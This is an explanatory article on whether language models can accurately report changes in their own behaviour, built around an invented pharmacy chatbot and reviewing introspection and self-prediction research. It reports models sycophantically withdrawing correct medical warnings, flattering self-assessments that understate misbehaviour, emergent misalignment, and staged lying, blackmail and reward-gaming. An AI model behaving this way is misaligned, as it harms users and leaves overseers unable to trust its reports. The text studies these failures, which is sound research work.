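# Self-knowledge in AI systems, the limits of their self-reports, and who answers for harm

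## What self-knowledge, disposition and responsibility mean here

Self-knowledge in an AI system is its ability to give true reports about its own behaviour, tendencies and internal states. Computer scientists study it by checking these reports against measurements, and philosophers have argued for much longer about how anyone knows their own mind. It matters in practice because developers keep altering systems that the public already uses, sometimes changing their behaviour in ways nobody intended. Whether a system can report such a change bears on who should answer for the harm that follows.

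In an invented case, a pharmacy chain uses a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, to answer customers' questions about medicines. In March the company that built the model replaces it with an updated version. The new version is as good at almost everything, but it withdraws correct warnings more often when customers dispute them. When the pharmacist who supervises the service asks the model whether the update has changed how it handles warnings, it answers that nothing has changed. Two weeks later a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can also take ibuprofen. The model correctly warns him about bleeding. He replies that he has always taken the two together, the model agrees that he can carry on, and he ends up in hospital.

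### Dispositions and changes

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and its measure is a rate. Write p(B | C, M) for the probability that model M shows behaviour B under conditions C. In the pharmacy, B is withdrawing a correct warning and C is a customer disputing it. Suppose the old version gave in 4 times in 100 and the new one gives in 22 times in 100. A change in disposition is the difference between two such rates:

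p(B | C, new) − p(B | C, old) = 0.22 − 0.04 = 0.18

The definition uses a rate because language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. No single conversation can therefore reveal a change. The man with the warfarin had a 1 in 25 chance of getting the same bad answer in February. With 100 test conversations for each version, a gap of 18 points is almost four times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error), and testers who looked for it would be unlikely to miss it. A rise from 4 to 6 in 100 would be much harder to detect, because it would take about 950 conversations with each version just to bring the gap up to twice its standard error.

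The stated conditions matter as much as the rate. If customers dispute a correct warning in one conversation out of 200, the share of all conversations that end in a withdrawn warning rises by only 0.09 percentage points, which barely changes the chain's overall figures.

### How a model comes to behave differently

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then normally stay the same across all conversations while the model is in use. The model combines the text it receives with the weights to compute further numbers, called activations, which depend on the text and which it uses to produce the next word. A change to the weights or the activations can change a disposition.

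Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on new examples. A developer who wants a friendlier assistant might fine-tune it on a few thousand friendly conversations. If the assistant in those conversations often gives in to the user, the model may start to give in more often too, although nobody intended this. Fine-tuning on faulty examples from one narrow area sometimes produces harmful behaviour across many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

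Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it works from scores. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. If the people scoring like to be told they are right, training makes agreement more probable, along with anything else they like.

A system prompt is text that the developer or the business using the model puts before each conversation, usually out of the customer's sight. It does not change the weights, but the activations depend on all the text so far. A line such as "never argue with a customer" could therefore make the model withdraw warnings more often, and deleting the line could bring the rate down again. This means the pharmacy chain could change the model's behaviour by itself. Someone with access to the running model can also alter its activations directly, and the effect on behaviour may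 end when they stop.

### Why a change is harder to report than a state

Some access to a state, such as being hungry now, is enough to report it, but reporting a change also requires a baseline, either the earlier rate or a record from which to work it out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) says that philosophers use the word for learning about one's mental states as they occur, or very shortly afterwards. If you know that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, you know it by memory. The entry also says that contemporary philosophers of mind generally do not believe that people can introspect their character traits directly. A disposition is much more like a trait than like a passing thought, so people probably can't introspect their dispositions directly either, and recognizing a change in disposition also involves a comparison with the past.

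A language model is worse placed than a person to tell whether it has changed, because a person has memories. The model that answers the pharmacist in March runs on the new weights and does not consult the old ones, even if the developer kept them. It normally has no record of how the old version behaved, unless the developer included such records in training or someone supplies them in the conversation. Without them, it has only general text about AI systems and their updates, which is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Some products store earlier conversations for the model to read, which gives it a rough baseline, though the pharmacist can read them too. The model is better placed to notice a brief interference with its activations, since it may be able to use the earlier part of the same conversation for comparison.

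There are three ways to find out about a change in a model. The first is to ask the model, which takes little effort. The second is to test it before release or watch it in use. This shows how often the new version behaves in a certain way, but it shows a change only if someone measured the old version under the same conditions. The third is to inspect the model's internals.

The numbers inside a model are hard to interpret, even though inspecting them sounds like the most direct method. Comparing two sets of weights shows immediately that they differ, but reveals almost nothing about which behaviour changed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a good way to check an interpretation. Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced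 it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as they would expect if their interpretation was right. Such checks take a lot of human work for each question.

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the score. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can carry enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They also report that the method helped researchers find out why early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to treat an English-speaking user as Russian. The descriptions pointed to the cause of this unwanted disposition, faulty fine-tuning data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers, but researchers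 needed the data themselves to confirm it.

### Privileged access

Asking a model about itself is more useful than reading its transcripts only if the model has a source of knowledge that the reader lacks. Philosophers call this privileged access. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a person as having privileged access to her mental states if she is better placed than anyone else to know about them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to rely on your face, your words or a medical measurement.

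For language models, Aoki and colleagues propose a strict version with two conditions. An observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity in question, and the model can, because its internal states encode it. They show why the first condition is needed using temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. One team found that a model could correctly name its own temperature after writing a sentence, which looked like introspection. Another team then found that, whatever the setting, a model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. The reports followed the style of the text, which any observer could see, and a different model shown the same text could also work out the temperature.

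A correct self-report (whatever a model says about its own behaviour, tendencies or internal state) does not by itself show privileged access. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even privileged access is not enough for full introspection. They point out that everything a language model does depends on its activations, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that judgement introspection. They would also require the model to represent its own states as states. This further requirement matters less to the pharmacist, who needs to know whether the model's answer tells her anything she could not find out without it.

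Given enough test conversations, an outsider can measure how often a model behaves in any way she thinks to check. So on the strict definition, a model has no privileged access to a disposition that shows up plainly in its outputs. It is more useful to ask whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider who has seen the same texts. If it does, its reports could help most with the rare kinds of conversation that nobody has tested.

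### What people report about themselves

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made this comparison in humans in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which reviewed earlier experiments and added new ones. In one of the new experiments, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied that it had played any part when the interviewer suggested it.

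An earlier experiment by Goethals and Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson recount, comes closer to the pharmacist's question. High school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing to integrate schools. A week or two later, they discussed busing in groups of three who agreed with one another, joined by a fourth student whom the experimenters had prepared to argue the opposite side. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions and reminded them that their answers were on file. Those who had changed sides remembered having always opposed busing. Nobody reported that the discussion had changed their mind, while students who had not been through it recalled their earlier views accurately. Despite the reminder, the students who changed sides had reconstructed their earlier opinion from their present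 one.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour mostly judge which causes would be plausible, as a stranger would, rather than looking inward. The best evidence is a study by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a job applicant's file and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts about her, such as whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, and asked the readers how each fact had affected their ratings. Other women, the observers, never saw the file and guessed the effects from one-line summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the readers' reports about their intelligence ratings correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three qualities, the readers' figures were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore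 proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only when it is more accurate than an observer's.

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the claim was impossible to refute as stated, because it did not define the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report and it used a notion of cause that ruled out access from the start. They also objected to the statistics, and when they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. They argued that it was better to ask under what conditions people have access than whether they have it at all. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, questioned the step from people's failure to name what an experimenter varied to the conclusion that they do not understand their own behaviour. That step is doubtful in the stockings study, because each shopper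 sees one table once and has no baseline for comparison, while the effect of position appears only in the choices of many shoppers.

The argument then stalled. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, recount that the psychologist Peter White judged the original claim untestable, partly because nobody can assume that access and accurate reporting go together. They instead had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and on some trials secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. In the original experiment, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as emotional, specific and certain as those for real choices.

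Smith and Miller's criticism seems fair against the sweeping claim that people have no access to their mental processes. It is weaker against the comparison with an observer, which remains a sensible test of any self-report. Language models suit that test better than shoppers do, because an experimenter can ask one model the same question a thousand times, change a single detail and measure the effect on that model.

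### Blame and the three parties

People usually blame an agent for a harm only if the agent knew or could have known that acting, or failing to act, risked the harm (the knowledge condition), and could have acted otherwise (the control condition). Both conditions go back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which makes allowance for what people do in ignorance or under force. Legal liability is separate, since in some areas of law a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was not at fault.

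Responsibility for harm depends largely on what someone "could have known". A driver who never has his brakes checked may not know that they are worn, but we blame him anyway. If a garage passed the brakes last week, he has an excuse, and the garage may be to blame. How much checking we expect depends on how bad the harm would be, how difficult or expensive the check is, and whether there were warning signs.

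Three parties might be responsible in the pharmacy case, including the system itself. The system had no baseline against which to detect the change, and it is disputed whether a language model could have acted otherwise in the sense that blame requires. When no party meets the conditions for blame but someone still seems answerable, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Another is the overseer, meaning the organisation that uses the system and the people it assigns to supervise it. The pharmacist did ask, but if a model's reports about its own past are weak evidence, asking was not much of a check. The chain may have had old conversations it could have used to test the new version. Whether she could have done this herself depends on whether anyone told her about the update, gave her the time and let her switch the service off.

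The developer, the organisation that trains and updates the model, chose the training examples and decided when to release the result. It had both versions and could have compared them. It is less clear whether the developer had any reason to test the model on disputed warnings about medicines, if it sells the same model to firms in many other industries.

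## Can a model predict its own behaviour?

The pharmacist asked the model whether anything had changed, and she had no way to check the answer. She could instead have asked it to predict how many of 100 customers who dispute a correct warning about painkillers would get it to withdraw the warning, and then asked the same about antibiotics and vitamins. Anyone with time to run the conversations can measure those rates and compare them with the model's predictions. Asking the model is useful if its predictions are more accurate than those of someone who never consulted it.

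### Scoring a prediction

Suppose the model withdraws correct warnings in 30% of disputes about painkillers, 20% about antibiotics and 10% about vitamins, but predicted 3%, 2% and 1%. The predictions are exactly proportional to the measured rates, so the correlation between them (r) is 1, the highest possible value. Yet the predictions are too low by 18 percentage points on average. A high r means the predictions separate risky topics from safe ones, which helps a supervisor decide where to look. A predictor that gives the same figure for every topic does not separate them, and scores an r of 0. The average error (predicted rate minus measured rate) shows whether the predictions make the model look better than it is.

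Even a high correlation between a model's predictions and its behaviour does not show self-knowledge. Customers may find it easier to argue any assistant out of a warning about painkillers than out of one about vitamins. If so, someone who had watched a few other assistants could rank the topics as accurately as the model does. The test therefore needs other predictors for comparison, such as a second model with the same information or the average behaviour of other models.

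### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on 2024 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 70B. They asked each model to predict something about an answer it had not yet given. For example, they asked what the second letter of its response would be if someone asked it for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, they asked it for the next country. If it said "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They also asked whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

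Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task the examples did not cover. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The examples alone might explain that gain, so they also fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in ability cannot explain both results. More data did not close the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35%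 after 10,000 examples. For the older GPT-3.5, the self-prediction advantage was less than one percentage point.

The trained models also got better at predicting the probabilities of their different answers, although the training examples recorded only the most likely answer. Suppose a model that has to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A good self-predictor should give "a" as the second letter with a probability of 70%. On a task like this, Llama's average error in predicting such probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on itself. A different model trained to predict Llama still had an error of 21.3.

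In the experiment closest to the pharmacy case, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o again on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved questions about the model's own behaviour. On new prompts where its answers had changed as a result, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, so they had shifted towards its new behaviour without anyone describing that behaviour to it. The model predicted only what it would do now and did not report that it had changed, but someone who had kept its earlier predictions could have compared the two sets and noticed a difference.

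The models' ability to predict their own behaviour was narrow. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also could not detect biases towards opinions in their own answers, which is closer to what the pharmacist wanted to know. Training did not consistently improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge.

### Simulating an answer

Binder and colleagues suspect that the trained models work out the answer they would give and then read the property off it. If the prompt is "Near the summits of Mount", the model internally arrives at "Fuji" and reports its second letter, "u". Singh and colleagues point out that this still gives the model privileged access, because an observer who sees only the prompt cannot recover "Fuji" from it. But the model does not need to represent its own states as states. Similarly, if you ask a friend which letter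 her answer to "What is the capital of France?" would start with, she can think "Paris" and say "P" without examining her own mind.

Simulation fits the evidence well, because it would work for short answers but fail for whole stories. It also explains why the predictions followed the changed behaviour, since a model simulates an answer with its new weights and needs no information about the change. But simulation is of limited use to the pharmacist. It predicts one answer to one prompt, and she could send the model that prompt and read the real answer.

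*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as learning about one's own internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party, with no special knowledge of the situation, could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper replies to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), which counts an accurate self-report as introspection if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Song and colleagues object with the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. The man correctly says that he has a fever, and the fever did cause the reading, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too.

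Song and colleagues also ran the experiment in which models' reports of their own temperature followed the style of the text. In a second part, four models judged whether sentences came from a high or a low setting, and no model judged its own sentences better than the others did. Aoki and colleagues describe this as a case where an outsider can infer the setting, but in Song and colleagues' results neither the model that wrote the sentences nor the outsiders beat random guessing. The task was hard to begin with, because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores for the next word. The activations therefore carry no trace of the setting until the chosen words come back as input.

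Taken literally, the definition also counts against the result about second letters. Anyone who can ask GPT-4o what the second letter of its answer would be can instead ask the question itself and read the answer, which takes about the same computation and gives far fewer errors. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models, presumably because they are thinking of an outsider who must predict the answer without running the model. A model that could accurately state its own rates, such as how often it gives in, would easily meet the definition, because measuring such a rate takes hundreds of conversations and asking the model takes one.

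### Asking for rates

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three of the most capable ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each of those three with its written reasoning on and off, which made twelve entries in total. Seven of the nine evaluations covered accuracy on exam questions, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, lying under pressure, misusing forbidden tools, picking a wrong answer because it earns more points, and blackmail or similar acts in staged scenarios. In the other two, the model played an airline's service agent, and the researchers counted how often it broke the airline's rules for an insistent customer and how often it passed the customer to a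 human.

The researchers compared fifteen methods of prediction. To avoid fooling themselves, they chose the settings for each method on one part of the data, wrote down thirteen expectations, and then scored the methods once on the rest. Nine expectations held as written, one held in part, and three failed.

The evaluation of sycophancy, or giving in to the user, is the closest to the pharmacy example. The model answers a multiple-choice exam question correctly, and the user insists that another option is right. Each condition is one exam subject, and its rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would change its answer in 100 such situations, it predicted 0 for every subject. Its real rates differed between subjects, so these predictions didn't show where it was weak. They then showed it the exact questions and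 had it predict its behaviour on each one, which raised r to +0.20. The other models' average rate for each subject was a better predictor of Llama's rate, with r = +0.37, and computing it didn't require questioning Llama.

The averages over all the models and evaluations look much the same:

| Basis of the prediction | r with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, model asked about itself | +0.04 |
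| Same description, model asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Model's own rates in other conditions, model asked about itself | +0.19 |
| Same rates, another model asked to predict | +0.28 |
| Exact test questions, model asked about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test questions, model asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
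| Other models' measured rates | +0.53 |

An r of +0.24 is low, since such predictions account for about 6% of the variation in the rates. More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance, so the generic question worked about as well as the personal one. The other models' answers about themselves did better than either.

Blandfort and Pawar also scored every model's answers against every model's behaviour. If the answers drew on self-knowledge, each model's answers should fit its own behaviour best. The answers scored +0.27 against the model's own behaviour and +0.25 against other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of 0.02. In the first part of the data, this advantage seemed concentrated in two evaluations, but the final test did not confirm that pattern.

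They conclude that the models have learned a general description of how AI assistants behave, probably from text about AI assistants, and repeat it in the first person. This is worse for the pharmacist than ordinary inaccuracy, because a description of assistants in general will be much the same before and after an update that affected only her model, so she cannot learn of the change from it.

After Blandfort and Pawar allowed for the average behaviour of the other models, a model's predictions from the exact questions still added a little predictive value (+0.12), and somewhat more on sycophancy (+0.21). This may be a trace of self-knowledge, or the model may have read the questions well and noticed something that the average did not capture. Blandfort and Pawar do not claim more than this.

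Records were more useful than introspection. A model that saw its own measured rates in some conditions predicted its rates in the others at +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, given the same rates, reached +0.28. The smaller models also read one another's records, and each had no advantage with its own. A pharmacy chain that kept old conversations could therefore give them to any capable model. Inventing test conversations was not an easy substitute. When another model wrote scenarios from a description and the researchers measured behaviour on those, the results predicted the real rates at only +0.14.

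### The flattering bias

The models did predict better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower. Seeing the exact questions reduced the gap to 9 points. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher accuracy for themselves.

The wording of the question seems to change the kind of answer the model gives. In an experiment on the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the final question. With "would you", 72% of the answers were exactly 0, compared with 49% when the question was about a typical AI assistant. "I would not" is a statement of policy, while the natural answer to a question about assistants in general is an estimate of frequency. The pharmacist, who wanted an estimate, would probably have got a statement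 of policy.

Describing the misbehaviour more plainly made the models' predictions worse. One of Google's Gemini models predicted that it would go for the extra points about 75% of the time, but this fell to 0% when the question spelled out that doing so meant choosing a wrong answer. The researchers also tried a method from surveys on embarrassing topics, in which the model reports how many items on a list apply to it but not which ones, and found no useful signal.

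Models give less flattering answers when asked about AI agents in general than when asked about themselves, but those answers are not always closer to the models' actual rates. On sycophancy, the models' estimates for themselves were 8 points too low on average, and their estimates for AI agents in general were 5 points too high. On choosing wrong answers for points, the personal estimates were only 2 points too low, while the general ones were 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results. They had predicted in advance that models would understate their own rates, and this held on all eight evaluations the prediction covered.

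### Larger models and further training

More capable models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the self-reports of the three most capable models scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller ones, with a margin of error from −0.12 to +0.17. This rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. Where the more capable models did predict their own behaviour better, they improved as much on questions about AI agents in general.

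Training is the other obvious remedy. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how readily each said yes to questions, a tendency that varies widely between models. The models became much better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed it. Llama-3.3-70B changed most, and the researchers say its predictions partly describe its behaviour before training. Their figures fit that description better for Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions matched its old behaviour at 0.95 and its new behaviour at 0.85. Llama's predictions matched its old behaviour at 0.74 and its new behaviour at 0.93. The problem does not arise every time, and the only way to detect it is to measure the behaviour again after training.

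Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training that had worked for Binder and colleagues. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported rates barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. The two papers are compatible because a model can learn to predict its answer to a particular prompt and still be poor at estimating how often it behaves that way across many prompts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but have not tested, that this may be because the answer to one prompt is present in the activations while the model processes that prompt, so training only has to connect it to a report, while a rate across many situations is not present in any single computation. These results don't settle whether a model can describe a tendency it was deliberately trained to have.

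### Where the test is weak

A model can only show self-knowledge where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to know with the formula

share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56, so a little over half of the reliable variation is the model's own. For accuracy on exam questions the share was only about 0.04, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. A failure to beat the outside predictors there says almost nothing about self-knowledge.

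The share was highest, at up to about 0.97, when the model acted as an airline agent. In long tasks like this, which involve many steps and the use of software tools, the model saw only the opening situation before predicting, so it may have failed because nobody could have foreseen how a long exchange with a customer would go. Each airline evaluation also had only seven conditions to rank. In several other long tasks, the most capable models never misbehaved, which left nothing to predict, and the researchers could not tell whether those models had recognised that they were being tested.

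The evaluation of demographic bias largely avoids both problems. The model is given the whole question before it predicts, and about three quarters of the reliable variation is specific to that model. Measurements for five of the twelve entries were too noisy to use. For the other seven, predictions from the exact questions reached +0.26, whether the model was asked about itself or about AI agents in general.

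## Can a model report that training has changed it?

Blandfort and Pawar tested models as their developers had released them, and found that the models' predictions about themselves fitted other AI assistants almost as well. They add that nothing in training favours models that describe themselves accurately. An experimenter can run a clearer test by giving a model an unusual tendency and then asking about it. General knowledge of AI assistants would help the model little in answering, because most assistants lack the tendency.

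### Describing a trained tendency

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. They then asked the models about themselves in conversations that contained none of the examples. The models could often describe what they had learned, an ability the researchers called behavioural self-awareness.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reused three of their settings. In the first, the model learns to take risks, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain one. In the second, it learns to write code with security flaws. In the third, it plays a word game in which it tries to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word itself or revealing what it is doing.

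Bozoukov and colleagues asked their models short questions about whether they preferred risk or safety, how secure their code was on a scale from 0 to 100, or which of ten words they wanted the user to say. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model from the original experiments that had learned to write flawed code and could state "The code I write is insecure". But *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which presents a way of training models to describe what they have learned, calls this ability unreliable in models without such training.

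A model that gives these answers is describing how it behaves now, which is different from detecting a change. One of the questions includes the fact that the model has been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way, so the model only has to identify which way. The pharmacist, by contrast, didn't know whether her model had changed at all. A correct answer is also weak evidence when the only options are "risk" and "safety", because a model that guesses will be right half the time.

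### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made guessing much harder. They invented tastes for 100 characters, each of whom always made the same kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. The two flats on offer always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight ω between −100 and +100, and Macbeth chose the flat with the higher score:

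score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the flat's values for the five attributes, on a common scale. Suppose the flats differ only in ceiling height, with a weight of +60, and natural light, with a weight of −40. A flat with values of 0.9 for height and 0.2 for light scores 54 − 8 = 46. A flat with values of 0.3 and 0.8 scores 18 − 32 = −14, so Macbeth chooses the first flat, which has the higher ceiling and less light.

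The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and worked out which weights the models were using. These were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, so that the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily each attribute counted. The weights the models reported matched the weights they were using less closely, with correlations of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

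The original models, which had not seen the examples, scored 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions, so general knowledge of what people want in a flat explains very little of the result. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found in people who report their own weights is about 0.80. Further fine-tuning on correct reports brought the models to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose reports they had not seen.

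It is less clear that the models were reporting on themselves. The training examples asked them to imagine being Macbeth, so they may have learned what Macbeth likes, as an observer would after watching him make 50 choices. Asking about Macbeth in the third person would help to distinguish this from self-knowledge. Separately, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have taught the models to give accurate reports as a side effect, without introspection.

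### Emergent misalignment

The fine-tuning in these experiments gave the models the tendency the researchers intended. Betley, Tan and colleagues described a less predictable effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. After they fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code, the models gave toxic and harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

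Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples are a control, and they show that learning to write flawed code cannot be the whole explanation.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) discusses one possible explanation, the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). On this account, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and later training determines which of them the assistant will be. An assistant that slips security flaws into someone's program is probably malicious, so training on such examples strengthens malicious traits in general. Training on examples of an assistant writing flawed code for a class would not have this effect, because that assistant is just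 being helpful.

Emergent misalignment is useful for testing self-reports because the change is large, a developer could cause it by accident, and the training examples don't describe the model itself.

### Ratings before and after repair

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied such a change and its reversal in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then tried to reverse the change by fine-tuning the first copy on the same questions with correct answers and the second on tasks with secure code. Including the three originals, this gave them 15 models.

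They measured three things in each model, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Harmfulness.** The model answered each of 320 provocative prompts ten times. Another model scored the answers, and only the most harmful of the ten counted.
- **Stated intentions.** The model chose between two options in imagined situations, such as avoiding harm or accepting it if this served its goals.
- **Self-rating.** The model said whether it was harmless or harmful in four ways: by choosing a word, giving a number, rating a statement about itself, and answering in one of two languages after reading that harmless agents use one and harmful agents the other. The self-rating is the average of the four.

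The wrong trivia answers had the larger effect. Average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 in the trivia models and to 0.39 in the code models. Self-ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.62 in the trivia models and to 0.36 in the code models. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking a model about itself can usefully supplement tests of its behaviour but cannot replace them.

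The second round of fine-tuning shows why it can't. In the trivia models, harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, while the self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The share of the damage that each measure shows as repaired is

recovery = (harmful − repaired) / (harmful − original)

The repair reversed 44% of the increase in harmfulness, (0.71 − 0.43) / (0.71 − 0.07), and 80% of the increase in the self-rating, (0.62 − 0.14) / (0.62 − 0.02). So the repair looked almost twice as complete in the models' self-ratings as in their behaviour.

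| Models | Harmfulness (original, harmful, repaired) | Recovery | Self-rating (original, harmful, repaired) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.07, 0.80, 0.18 | 85% | 0.00, 0.64, 0.00 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.08, 0.60, 0.52 | 15% | 0.00, 0.59, 0.26 | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.07, 0.73, 0.60 | 20% | 0.06, 0.63, 0.17 | 81% |
| Trivia average | 0.07, 0.71, 0.43 | 44% | 0.02, 0.62, 0.14 | 80% |
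| Code average | 0.07, 0.39, 0.24 | 47% | 0.02, 0.36, 0.23 | 38% |

The gap is widest in the two smaller trivia models. GPT-4.1 nano was still almost as harmful as before the repair, but its self-rating had fallen most of the way back. The code models' self-ratings instead understated their recovery on average. The code version of GPT-4.1 mini rated itself more harmful after the repair (0.31, up from 0.24), although its harmfulness had dropped from 0.56 to 0.32.

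Part of the gap in the trivia models comes from how the researchers measured harmfulness. A model that cuts its harmful answers from 30% to 5% still has a 40% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in ten attempts, so counting only the worst of the ten understates the improvement. A rough correction, which treats all prompts as equally risky and every answer as either fully harmful or harmless, raises the recovery in behaviour from 44% to about 57%, still well below 80%.

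The 0.79 correlation is also less reassuring for anyone checking a repair. It covers original, harmful and repaired models together, and the originals are near the bottom on both measures. For the six repaired models alone, the published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models.

### Who noticed the change

Vaugrante and colleagues had each model rate its present state, then compared the ratings. They describe the models as aware of their transitions, but no model had to report one. Repaired GPT-4.1 could rate itself 0.00 without knowing that it had ever been harmful.

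This works around the missing baseline, because the developer could ask every version the same questions and keep the answers. A jump from 0.02 to 0.62 would be a clear warning, and asking takes very little effort. The pharmacy chain could do the same if it started asking before the update.

The wording of the questions would have to stay the same, because it affects the answers. The harmful trivia models looked worst when they had to choose between two words and least bad when they had to give a number.

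### Why other tests found so little self-knowledge

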